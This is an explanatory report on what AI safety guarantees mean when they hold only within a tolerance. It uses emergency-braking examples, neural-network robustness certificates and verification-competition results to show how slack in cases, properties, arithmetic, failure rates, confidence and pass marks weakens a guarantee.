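# What a safety guarantee means when it holds only within a tolerance

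## What a tolerance is and where it enters a guarantee

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will behave acceptably in some range of situations, together with the evidence for it: a proof, a statistical argument or a set of test results. Nearly all such guarantees come with a tolerance, or slack, which is the amount by which a guarantee may fall short of its ideal statement and still count as met. The idea is much older than AI. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of a grocery scale that conforms if it shows anything from 999.5 g to 1,000.5 g for a 1 kg weight. The meaning of that half gram is obvious, but a tolerance for an AI system is often harder to interpret, because slack can be in several parts of the claim and the same small number means something different in each.

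Take a car with automatic emergency braking. A neural network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle, a controller decides when and how hard to brake, and the car must come to rest at least 2 m short of the obstacle. Suppose the manufacturer offers four guarantees:

- The sensor guarantee: approaching at 40 km/h on a straight, flat, dry road, the car meets the requirement for every sensor error up to 0.1 m.
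- The distance guarantee: from every speed between 10 and 60 km/h on the same kind of road, with an accurate sensor, the car meets the requirement up to 0.01 m. A stop at 1.99 m counts.
- The failure-rate guarantee: in everyday traffic the car stops too close in at most 1 run in 1,000, stated with 95% confidence.
- The test-score guarantee: the car passed 99% of the test scenarios, on a list of 100.

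Researchers would get the sensor guarantee from a robustness certificate, the distance guarantee from a logic solver that permits small numerical errors, the failure-rate guarantee from random sampling, and the test-score guarantee from an ordinary evaluation with a pass mark.

### Why none of the four implies another

None of these four guarantees implies any of the others, because for each one we can describe a car that violates it but meets the other three.

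With an accurate sensor, a hypothetical car stops at a distance of 2.05 m, whatever its initial speed. It stops 1 cm closer for every centimetre by which the sensor overestimates the distance. If the sensor overestimates by 0.1 m, the car stops at 1.95 m, so the sensor guarantee is false. The distance guarantee still holds because it covers only an accurate sensor. If overestimates above 0.05 m occur in 1 run in 10,000, the failure-rate guarantee holds too. On a test track with a freshly calibrated sensor, the car passes every test.

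Another car has a blind spot. It stops at a comfortable 2.5 m when braking from any speed except those between 57.30 and 57.31 km/h, where it stops at 1.5 m and breaks the distance guarantee. But if speeds in traffic are spread evenly between 10 and 60 km/h, the blind spot affects only 1 run in 5,000. No scenario on the test list falls in the blind spot, and the sensor guarantee applies only at 40 km/h.

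A car can break only the failure-rate guarantee if it stops 2.5 m from obstacles on dry roads and 1 m from them on wet ones. If 1 run in 50 takes place in the wet, the car fails twenty times as often as the guarantee permits. Both dry-road guarantees still hold, and failing the single wet scenario on the test list lowers the car's score by only one point out of 100. Another car might stop too close only when the obstacle is just behind the crest of a hill. Such obstacles occur in 1 run in 10,000, but the test engineers included five of them because they wanted hard cases. This car scores 95%, which breaks the test-score guarantee, while the other guarantees hold.

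These cars are counterexamples to all twelve possible implications. One of the twelve would hold if the manufacturer had proved the sensor guarantee for every speed instead of only for 40 km/h, because an error of zero is within 0.1 m and a gap of 2 m is more than 1.99 m. So whether one guarantee implies another depends on which cases each covers, as well as on the size of the slack.

Something like the blind-spot car has occurred in practice. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a neural driving controller that had no crashes from 1,000 starting conditions. Formal verification of the same controller then took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions of possible counterexamples. Simulations from representative starting points in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default traffic simulation and 8,713 in a simulation of braking traffic.

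### The general form, and six places for slack

All four guarantees are versions of one statement: for every case x in a set X, a property holds. It is convenient to write the property as an inequality,

for all x in X: f(x) ≥ 0.

In the braking example, x is one complete run, including its speed, road and sensor error, and f(x) is the final gap in metres minus 2. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) puts the robustness of image classifiers into the same form. There, X contains every input within a fixed distance of a given input, and f measures how far the original class's score exceeds that of each other class.

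The quantity f(x) is also the margin, the distance between the system's actual value and the limit at which it would fail. A car that stops at 2.4 m has a margin of 0.4 m. For a set of cases, the smallest margin is the one that matters.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) requires three components in any quantitative safety guarantee: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In this report's terms, the world model determines which runs are possible and how each one ends, the specification defines the property, and the verifier supplies the evidence. A tolerance can enter through any of these components, at six points in total.

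| Where the slack sits | Ideal statement | Statement with slack |
|---|---|---|
| Set of cases | Every run the car will ever make | Runs with a sensor error up to 0.1 m |
| Property | Final gap of at least 2 m | Final gap of at least 1.99 m |
| Arithmetic | The proof and the car use the same exact numbers | Both round, perhaps differently |
| Failure rate | No run fails | At most 1 run in 1,000 fails |
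| Confidence | The bound is certainly true | An unlucky sample yields a false bound at most 5% of the time |
| Pass mark | The car passes every scenario | The car passes 99 of 100 |

The set of cases is the easiest to overlook, because it can sound complete when it isn't. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a verification method on an image-based braking controller, with distances from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 30. An image generator stands in for the camera, and its pictures vary only with the distance and four other variables, none larger than 0.01 in magnitude. The set therefore excludes street scenes that the generator cannot produce, even when the distance and speed are within range.

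Sometimes a guarantee can be true only if it tolerates some rate of failure. The car in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) finds obstacles with a neural object detector, and if the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake at all. Some misses are bound to happen, so the paper cannot guarantee that every run is safe and works with probabilities instead.

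Real safety rules combine several kinds of slack. UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking, whose text appears in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021), sets its performance limits for flat, dry roads, daylight of at least 1,000 lux and temperatures not below freezing. Within those conditions, a passenger car must avoid a stationary car from speeds up to 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it may still hit the stationary car at 35 km/h. The car must pass two runs of each test scenario, with one repeat allowed after a failure, and up to 10% of the runs in a category may fail. A vehicle can therefore comply and still crash, on a dry road in good light, at a speed that would injure people. The rule states all of this openly, so it isn't at fault, but "complies with the emergency-braking regulation" is a much weaker claim than it sounds.

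### Soundness, completeness and the direction of error

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if it establishes every true property. A verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but not complete, while one that always answers "true" is complete but not sound. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example, a search for failures that reports "true" whenever it finds none. The search is complete because it will find no failures where none exist, but it is not sound because it may miss some that do. Ordinary testing works the same way, so the driving controller that had no crashes in 1,000 runs could still crash.

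Soundness also holds only relative to a description of the system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at level 2 and sound bounds on the probability of failure, including proofs, at level 9. The scale ranks types of evidence rather than how much they cover. The car that fails behind hill crests, for example, has level 9 evidence for its behaviour on flat roads and a poor score on a level 2 test.

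Once slack is present, a method can err towards caution, by rejecting some systems that are fine, or towards false assurance, by accepting some that are not. Metrologists call the corresponding risks the producer's risk, which OIML defines as the probability that a conforming item will fail inspection, and the consumer's risk, which it defines as the probability that a non-conforming item will pass.

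The same slack can err toward safety or away from it, depending on the question. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) studied solvers, programs that decide whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula, and let them loosen each constraint by a small amount δ. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) gives the rule for inequalities, which is that t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ. Suppose engineers set δ to 0.01 m and ask the solver for a dangerous run, one that ends less than 2 m from the obstacle. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no run ends less than 2 m away, without any slack. The answer "δ-satisfiable" means only that some run ends less than 2.01 m away. The solver must therefore answer "δ-satisfiable" if the worst run ends below 2 m, and "unsatisfiable" if it ends at 2.01 m or more. If the worst run ends between those limits,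 either answer is correct, and *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) notes that "δ-satisfiable" can be a false alarm. Gao and colleagues see little problem with this because, they argue, a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice.

Suppose the engineers instead ask for a brake setting that stops the car at least 2 m away. "δ-satisfiable" then means that some setting stops it at least 1.99 m away. The solver and δ are the same as before, but the tolerance can now let through a setting that falls short of the requirement. The manufacturer's distance guarantee has the same form. A car that stops 1.995 m away every time satisfies the guarantee but violates the 2 m requirement every time.

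Whether the slack matters depends on the margin. A slack of 0.01 m can change the verdict only for a car whose worst run ends within a centimetre of the limit. If the worst run ends at 2.4 m, the slack cannot change the verdict under either question.

### Tolerance and uncertainty

A tolerance is what people agree to accept, as distinct from uncertainty, which is what they do not know. OIML treats evaluating measurement uncertainty as a technical problem and choosing the limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong.

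Emergency braking shows how much room there is for such decisions. The later version of the UN regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) keeps the 10% allowance for failed runs with cars and pedestrians and adds one of 20% for bicycles. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, chose differently. Its rule requires no contact at all on the test track, and in a notice in the Federal Register (2024) it turned down requests from carmakers to permit contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass on, for example, 5 runs out of 7. The carmakers had pointed to variability between runs. That variability is a fact to measure. How many failures to accept because of it is a separate choice, and the regulator argued its case on the low-speed allowance from consequences, estimating that contact with pedestrians at such speeds would add 2,192 minor injuries,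 34 moderate or serious ones and one death a year. (The rule is not yet binding. In November 2026, as Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported, the agency proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.)

A safety argument usually has to show that an uncertainty fits within a tolerance. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle controller that stays safe as long as the error in the estimated distance is within ±0.14, which is its tolerance. The actual error comes from the network's ordinary inaccuracy and the further change that a disturbed input causes, so the argument works only if the two together stay within ±0.14.

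The failure-rate guarantee combines both ideas. The 1 in 1,000 is a tolerance, the failure rate the manufacturer accepts. The 95% reflects uncertainty about the true rate, because a random sample can be unrepresentative, though settling for 95% is also a choice. More test runs can reduce that uncertainty, but they don't lower the car's actual failure rate.

### Symbols

The literature uses ε and δ for most of the quantities in this section. Szász and colleagues write ε for the distance within which an input may vary, whereas *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* writes δ for the change in the input and ε for the resulting change in the output. In *Closing the Loop*, δ is a time step of 0.05. In statistical work, ε is often the tolerated failure rate and δ the chance of an unlucky sample. The letter p is also ambiguous, since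 Szász and colleagues use it for the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. From here on, each symbol has one meaning, even where the original papers use different notation.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Radius | Largest change to an input that a robustness certificate covers, in a stated norm | 0.1 m |
| δ | Logical slack | Numerical error allowed in each constraint when a solver answers whether a formula can be satisfied | 0.01 m |
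| p | Tolerated failure rate | Largest probability of failure that a statistical guarantee permits | 0.001 |
| α | Error probability | Chance that the procedure yields a false guarantee because the sample was unlucky | 0.05 |

Confidence is 1 − α, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05. With everything else fixed, a larger ε makes a guarantee stronger because it covers more cases, while a larger δ, p or α makes it weaker or less informative.

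## Robustness certificates inside a ball of inputs

The sensor guarantee for the braking car covers every sensor error up to 0.1 m, so if the obstacle is 20 m away, it covers every reading from 19.9 m to 20.1 m. A robustness certificate gives the same kind of guarantee for inputs that consist of many numbers, such as images. It applies to a classifier, which is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels. The certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to an input x and to every input within a radius ε of x. The inputs within that radius form the ball around x.

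Tests can miss failures in image classifiers too. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. An automated attack with 200 search steps and 10 random restarts found no image within a radius of 0.1 of the original that changed the network's answer. An exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

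### The ball and the claim

The shape of the ball depends on the norm. Three norms are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

If one number changes by 3 and another by 4, the change measures 4 in ℓ∞, 5 in ℓ2 and 7 in ℓ1.

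The difference is large for images. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every number move by 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and moving them all that far gives an ℓ2 change of 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 excludes that change but lets a single number move by 127 steps, which the ℓ∞ ball excludes. Neither ball contains the other, so a radius means little unless the norm is also stated.

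The network picks the label with the highest score. If y is its label for x, the margin f(x′) at another input x′ is the score of y there minus the highest score of any other label, and the certificate establishes that

f(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines provable robustness with a strict inequality, because a tie would leave the label undecided.

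A robustness certificate proves that a network gives the same label to every input in the ball, not that the label is correct. If a network mistakes a truck for a frog, a certificate can prove that it will call every image in the ball a frog. Even a label that is correct at the centre is correct throughout the ball only if the ball is small enough that the true label does not change inside it.

### Certified accuracy

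Each certificate covers one input, so Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, treat one network, one image, one radius and one time limit as a single verification problem. To summarise many such problems, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. For CIFAR-10, the test inputs are usually the 10,000 images set aside for testing, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

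A certified accuracy of 66% on that set therefore means 6,600 proofs, each covering one ball. The proofs do not cover images outside those balls, such as a new photograph of the same truck from a metre further back. A guarantee for the new photograph requires a new certificate, which can establish only that the answer is stable, because nobody has supplied the correct label. It is reasonable to expect about 66% of similar photographs to pass too, but that figure is an estimate from a sample and carries the usual statistical uncertainty.

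Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of test inputs for which a network gives the correct label everywhere in the surrounding ball. A verifier may fail to prove robustness that exists, so the certified figure can be too low. Attacks give an upper bound, because they may miss an input that the network mislabels. Croce and colleagues found the lower bounds so pessimistic for many networks that their public ranking uses only attacks.

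### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to prove a claim about a whole ball is to work out, layer by layer, a range that each number in the network cannot leave. This is interval bound propagation, and a network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how it works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. At the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the margin f is 2. Now let each coordinate vary by up to ε, with ε no larger than 1, so that the possible inputs form an ℓ∞ ball around (1, 1).

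| Quantity | Value at (1, 1) | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 − ε to 1 + ε |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 − 2ε to 2 + 2ε |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | −2ε to 2ε |
| h₁ | 2 | 2 − 2ε to 2 + 2ε |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 2ε |
| f | 2 | 2 − 6ε to 2 + 2ε |

The lower end of the last range is the smallest h₁ minus twice the largest h₂, which is (2 − 2ε) − 2(2ε) = 2 − 6ε. This is positive whenever ε is below 1/3, so the method certifies every radius below 1/3.

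The same method works for networks of any size. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b, then a range with midpoint c and half-width r becomes one with midpoint Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

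The
 true radius of the small network is 1/2, which is larger than 1/3. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁, which is smallest at the corner (1 + ε, 1 − ε), where it equals 2 − 4ε. Where x₁ is less than x₂, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2 − 2ε. The true minimum is therefore 2 − 4ε, so the label is stable for every radius below 1/2. At radius 1/2, the margin reaches zero at the point (1.5, 0.5).

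Interval bounds on the difference between h₁ and h₂ are loose because they allow both to take their worst values at the same time. The smallest h₁ needs x₁ = 1 − ε, while the largest h₂ needs x₁ = 1 + ε. Troxell and colleagues build this kind of conflict into test networks. For instance, two hidden units receive the same number s, but one adds b to it and the other adds a smaller constant c. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two units separately may compute a negative lower bound for it.

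Because of this looseness, the verifier can fail to certify a safe ball. At ε = 0.4, for example, intervals give a lower bound of −0.4 when the true minimum is 0.4. But the verifier cannot certify an unsafe ball, because if a lower bound is positive, the true minimum must be positive too. In the terms of the previous section, the method is sound but not complete.

How a network is trained also affects how loose the bounds are. Gowal and colleagues included the interval bound in the quantity that training minimises and slowly increased the radius from zero. The networks adapted so that this simple bound was fairly tight.

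### Closing the gap by splitting

One way to tighten loose bounds is branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces, bounds each piece, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose.

At ε = 0.4, the ball around (1, 1) is a square that runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in each direction. If we cut it into four equal squares and apply intervals to each, three of them get positive lower bounds, of 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6. The fourth, where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, gets a bound of exactly zero. Cutting that square into four again gives bounds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. All seven pieces now have positive bounds, which proves the claim that intervals could not prove in one step.

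Verifiers for larger networks often split on hidden units instead. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call a ReLU unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the ball. In the small network, only h₂ is unstable. Splitting on it produces the two cases worked out above, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. In each case the network is a linear formula with a minimum that can be computed exactly. The smaller of the two minima, 2 − 4ε, is the network's true minimum over the ball.

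The split helps only if the verifier keeps track of the formulas for h₁ and h₂. If it tracks only their ranges, h₁ can still be as low as 2 − 2ε and h₂ as high as 2ε in the first case, so the bound stays at 2 − 6ε. CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues build on, carries linear expressions back through the network to the inputs and encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines. On the small network, this happens to be enough without a split. Inside the ball, h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε, so f is at least 2x₂ − 2ε, which is at least 2 − 4ε. In deeper networks, the straight lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum, which splitting then closes.

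Once a verifier has split every unstable unit, no gap remains, so with unlimited time the method is complete. The trouble is the number of cases, which can double with each unit: 30 unstable units can produce about a billion. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping early still leaves a valid lower bound, so running out of time costs certificates but does not create false ones. (All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, which can break a proof that is correct on paper.)

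### Limiting the slope

Another kind of certificate depends on how fast the margin f can change. If f changes by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, then a positive margin f(x) stays positive at every input closer to x than f(x)/K. The number K is a Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) obtains one for a whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers.

In the small network, the first layer multiplies every ℓ2 distance by √2, ReLU never increases a distance, and the last step multiplies distances by at most √5. The product of these factors is √10, so dividing the margin of 2 at (1, 1) by √10 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.63. This is also the true radius, since the margin reaches zero at (1.2, 0.4), which is exactly 2/√10 from (1, 1).

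The product is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. Most layers do not, and multiplying their maximum stretch factors can give a K so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Hu and colleagues therefore build their network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these methods, a network with a small Lipschitz constant still gets certified radii close to zero unless training also gives it large margins.

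### Randomized smoothing

All the methods so far require some knowledge of the network's interior. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that requires none. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new "smoothed" classifier. The smoothed classifier labels an input x with the label that the base classifier most often gives to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every number.

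Suppose the base classifier returns label A for at least a share q of the noisy copies, where q is more than 1/2. The certified radius is how far x can move before A might lose its majority, and the derivation takes four steps:

1. Move x by a distance r in some direction. Only the part of the noise along that direction matters. Call it t. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
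2. Nothing is known about the base classifier except q, so assume the worst one that fits. Noisy copies with a large t become relatively more common after the move, so the worst base classifier gives the wrong answer there. It returns A when t is below some cutoff and another label above it.
3. For A to have probability q before the move, the cutoff must be σΦ⁻¹(q). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
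4. After the move, the noisy copies are closer to the cutoff by r, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ).

That probability is above 1/2 as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(q).

With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If x moves by 1.0, the classifier still labels at least about 63% of the noisy copies A. With q = 0.6, the radius shrinks to 0.13. Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier in step 2 changes its answer just beyond the guaranteed radius.

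The 0.99 means that the base classifier gives the same label to at least 99% of the noisy copies. It is not a success rate for the smoothed classifier, which goes by the majority, so its label does not change within the radius.

The probability of error comes from estimating q. Nobody can compute q exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label and a fresh 100,000 to count how often it appears, then take a lower confidence bound on the true share. If the bound is above 1/2, the procedure returns the label and a radius. Otherwise it abstains. They set the error probability α to 0.001, so the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image. Over 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

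For q to reach 0.99 with 100,000 samples, the base classifier has to return A on about 99,100 of them. If it returns A at the same rate on only 10,000 samples, the lower bound drops to about 0.988 and the radius from 1.16 to 1.12. Even if the classifier returns A on every sample, the certified radius with σ = 0.5 is at most about 1.60 from 10,000 samples and 1.91 from 100,000. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses the smaller number, certifying CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 samples and the same α.

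The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. A company that certified the smoothed version but shipped the original network to save computing time would have no guarantee. A company that ships the smoothed version can only approximate it, by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of each input. Cohen and colleagues have the classifier abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. They note that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius may be able to force abstentions. An abstention could be as bad as a wrong label for a car that must decide whether to brake.

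### Accuracies and network sizes in 2025 and 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for six networks trained with a recent method that builds on interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes CNN-7, a seven-layer design, as standard in this field. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. All radii are in ℓ∞, and "undecided" means that a leading branch-and-bound verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 1,000 seconds.

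| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

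Because some cases are undecided, each network's robust accuracy is known only within a range. At 2/255, that range is 66.04% to 72.62% for the ordinary CNN-7 and 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide version, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

Certifying robustness at 8/255 greatly reduces accuracy. The networks certified at that radius mislabel more than 40% of unaltered images. The best network in the 2021 RobustBench ranking labelled 92% correctly and withstood known attacks on 67%, though without any proof. Progress in certification has also been slow, since Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% at this radius in 2018, only 3.5 points below the best figure in the table. The table does not include the record, however. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the clear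 leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Hu and colleagues have also scaled Lipschitz methods to networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They report that most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, their networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. But they reached this size by designing the network around the certificate, and their design leaves out attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models, because nobody has a straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

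Verifiers that accept networks of other designs work at a smaller scale. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition, which use attention, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the networks for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems have 2.5 to 3.8 million. The 2025 and 2026 competitions both included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only one pixel vary. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of a certificate from the size of the network unless they also know the size of the ball.

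Smoothing has no such limit on size, since it only needs to run the base classifier. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. The main drawback is speed, as each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on their hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and cuts the time by almost a factor of ten.

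### What a ball means for text

The numbers that vary inside a ball can describe things other than pixels, such as a camera's position. In MetaRoom, a set of competition problems, the camera moves and the task is to determine whether the network still recognises the object in view. The radii are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, but they have a physical meaning. Text is harder because a word can't change by 1%, as a pixel's brightness can. Replacing one word with another is a discrete change, and a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

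A common answer is to put the ball in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a sentence, such that sentences with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, works this way. It has two collections of sentences, one about users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one about medical questions to chatbots. Its designers constructed the verification problems as follows:

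1. Take a sentence from the class that the network must recognise, and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
2. Convert every variant into an embedding of 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings, with a separate range for each of the 30 numbers.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that a small network with 128 hidden units puts every point in the box in the right class.

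The box replaces the ball of radius ε. Each number has its own range, so the box can be wide in some directions and narrow in others. The 2026 competition used 1,080 of these problems, with 20 seconds for each.

A proof covers every sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, including rephrasings that nobody thought of, but it is hard to say which sentences those are. A new way of asking "Are you a robot?" may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box may also contain sentences that mean something else. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the variants were at (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7). The smallest box around them also includes (0.3, 0.9), which is off the line they form. If a sentence with a different meaning is there, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. The proof also covers only the small network, not the much larger model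 that computes the embeddings or any chatbot that the small network is meant to protect.

The alternative is to limit the number of edits instead of using embeddings. A certificate might claim, for example, that replacing up to two words with synonyms from a permitted list never changes the label. The permitted sentences still form a ball, where the distance is the number of changed words and ε = 2. For a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word, the ball contains 4,851 sentences, few enough to test one by one. If all 20 words may change, it contains about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, so a verifier needs bounds instead. It can enclose the numerical representations of each word and its synonyms in a box and propagate intervals from there. Ladner and colleagues cite certificates of this general kind for word and symbol substitutions.

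A limit on edits is easier to interpret than a box in an embedding space, because a reader can check whether the certificate covers any given sentence. With ε = 2, for example, a sentence with three replaced words is outside the ball, and so is one that says the same thing in a different order.

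## How large the ball should be

The braking car's sensor guarantee has a radius of 0.1 m, which makes sense if the sensor's errors stay within 0.1 m. Radii for image classifiers rarely have such a clear meaning. In the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choices are 8/255 for small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. The certificate leaves out changes that the system will meet if the radius is too small, but a radius that is too large requires the network to keep its answer even after the correct answer has changed.

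### Where 8/255 and 0.3 came from

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early argument for particular sizes. Digital images often store each brightness value in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. For images of digits, they used a radius of 0.25, a quarter of the range, because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after every pixel has changed by that much.

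The standard radii go back at least to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who used 0.3 for digits and 8 brightness steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted the ball to contain images that look alike, and noted that no defence could work at a radius above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn every image the same grey. Neither point explains the choice of 0.3 or 8/255 in particular. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) wrote that they knew of no stated reasons for the standard radii. They also found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three recent machine learning conferences gave results for only one radius.

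Since then the numbers have spread by citation. Croce and colleagues took 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet from earlier papers when they set up their RobustBench ranking. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, then used 4/255 for medical images, describing it as common and citing RobustBench. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster training of robust networks, uses 8/255 on most datasets because earlier work did. Its one exception is a radius of 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, chosen so that the changes stay invisible and don't alter the true label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already asked researchers, in a checklist, to justify any norm limit they place on an attacker.

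### Which reasons support a safety claim

Researchers choose a radius mainly to cover known physical error, to keep changes imperceptible, to allow comparison with earlier papers, or to stay within the limits of current methods. To support a safety claim, the radius has to be at least as large as the disturbances the system will face, but small enough that the correct answer is the same everywhere in the ball.

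Engineers can choose the radius from measured physical error. If a camera's noise never moves a pixel by more than 3 brightness steps, a radius of 3/255 covers it. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) instead starts from the allowed change in output, for networks that output a number rather than a label. The user states how far the output may shift, and the method searches for the largest radius at which the worst possible shift stays within that limit. For the vehicle controller that tolerates an error of ±0.14 in its distance estimate, engineers could subtract the network's ordinary inaccuracy from 0.14, use the remainder as the limit, and compare the resulting radius with the measured noise.

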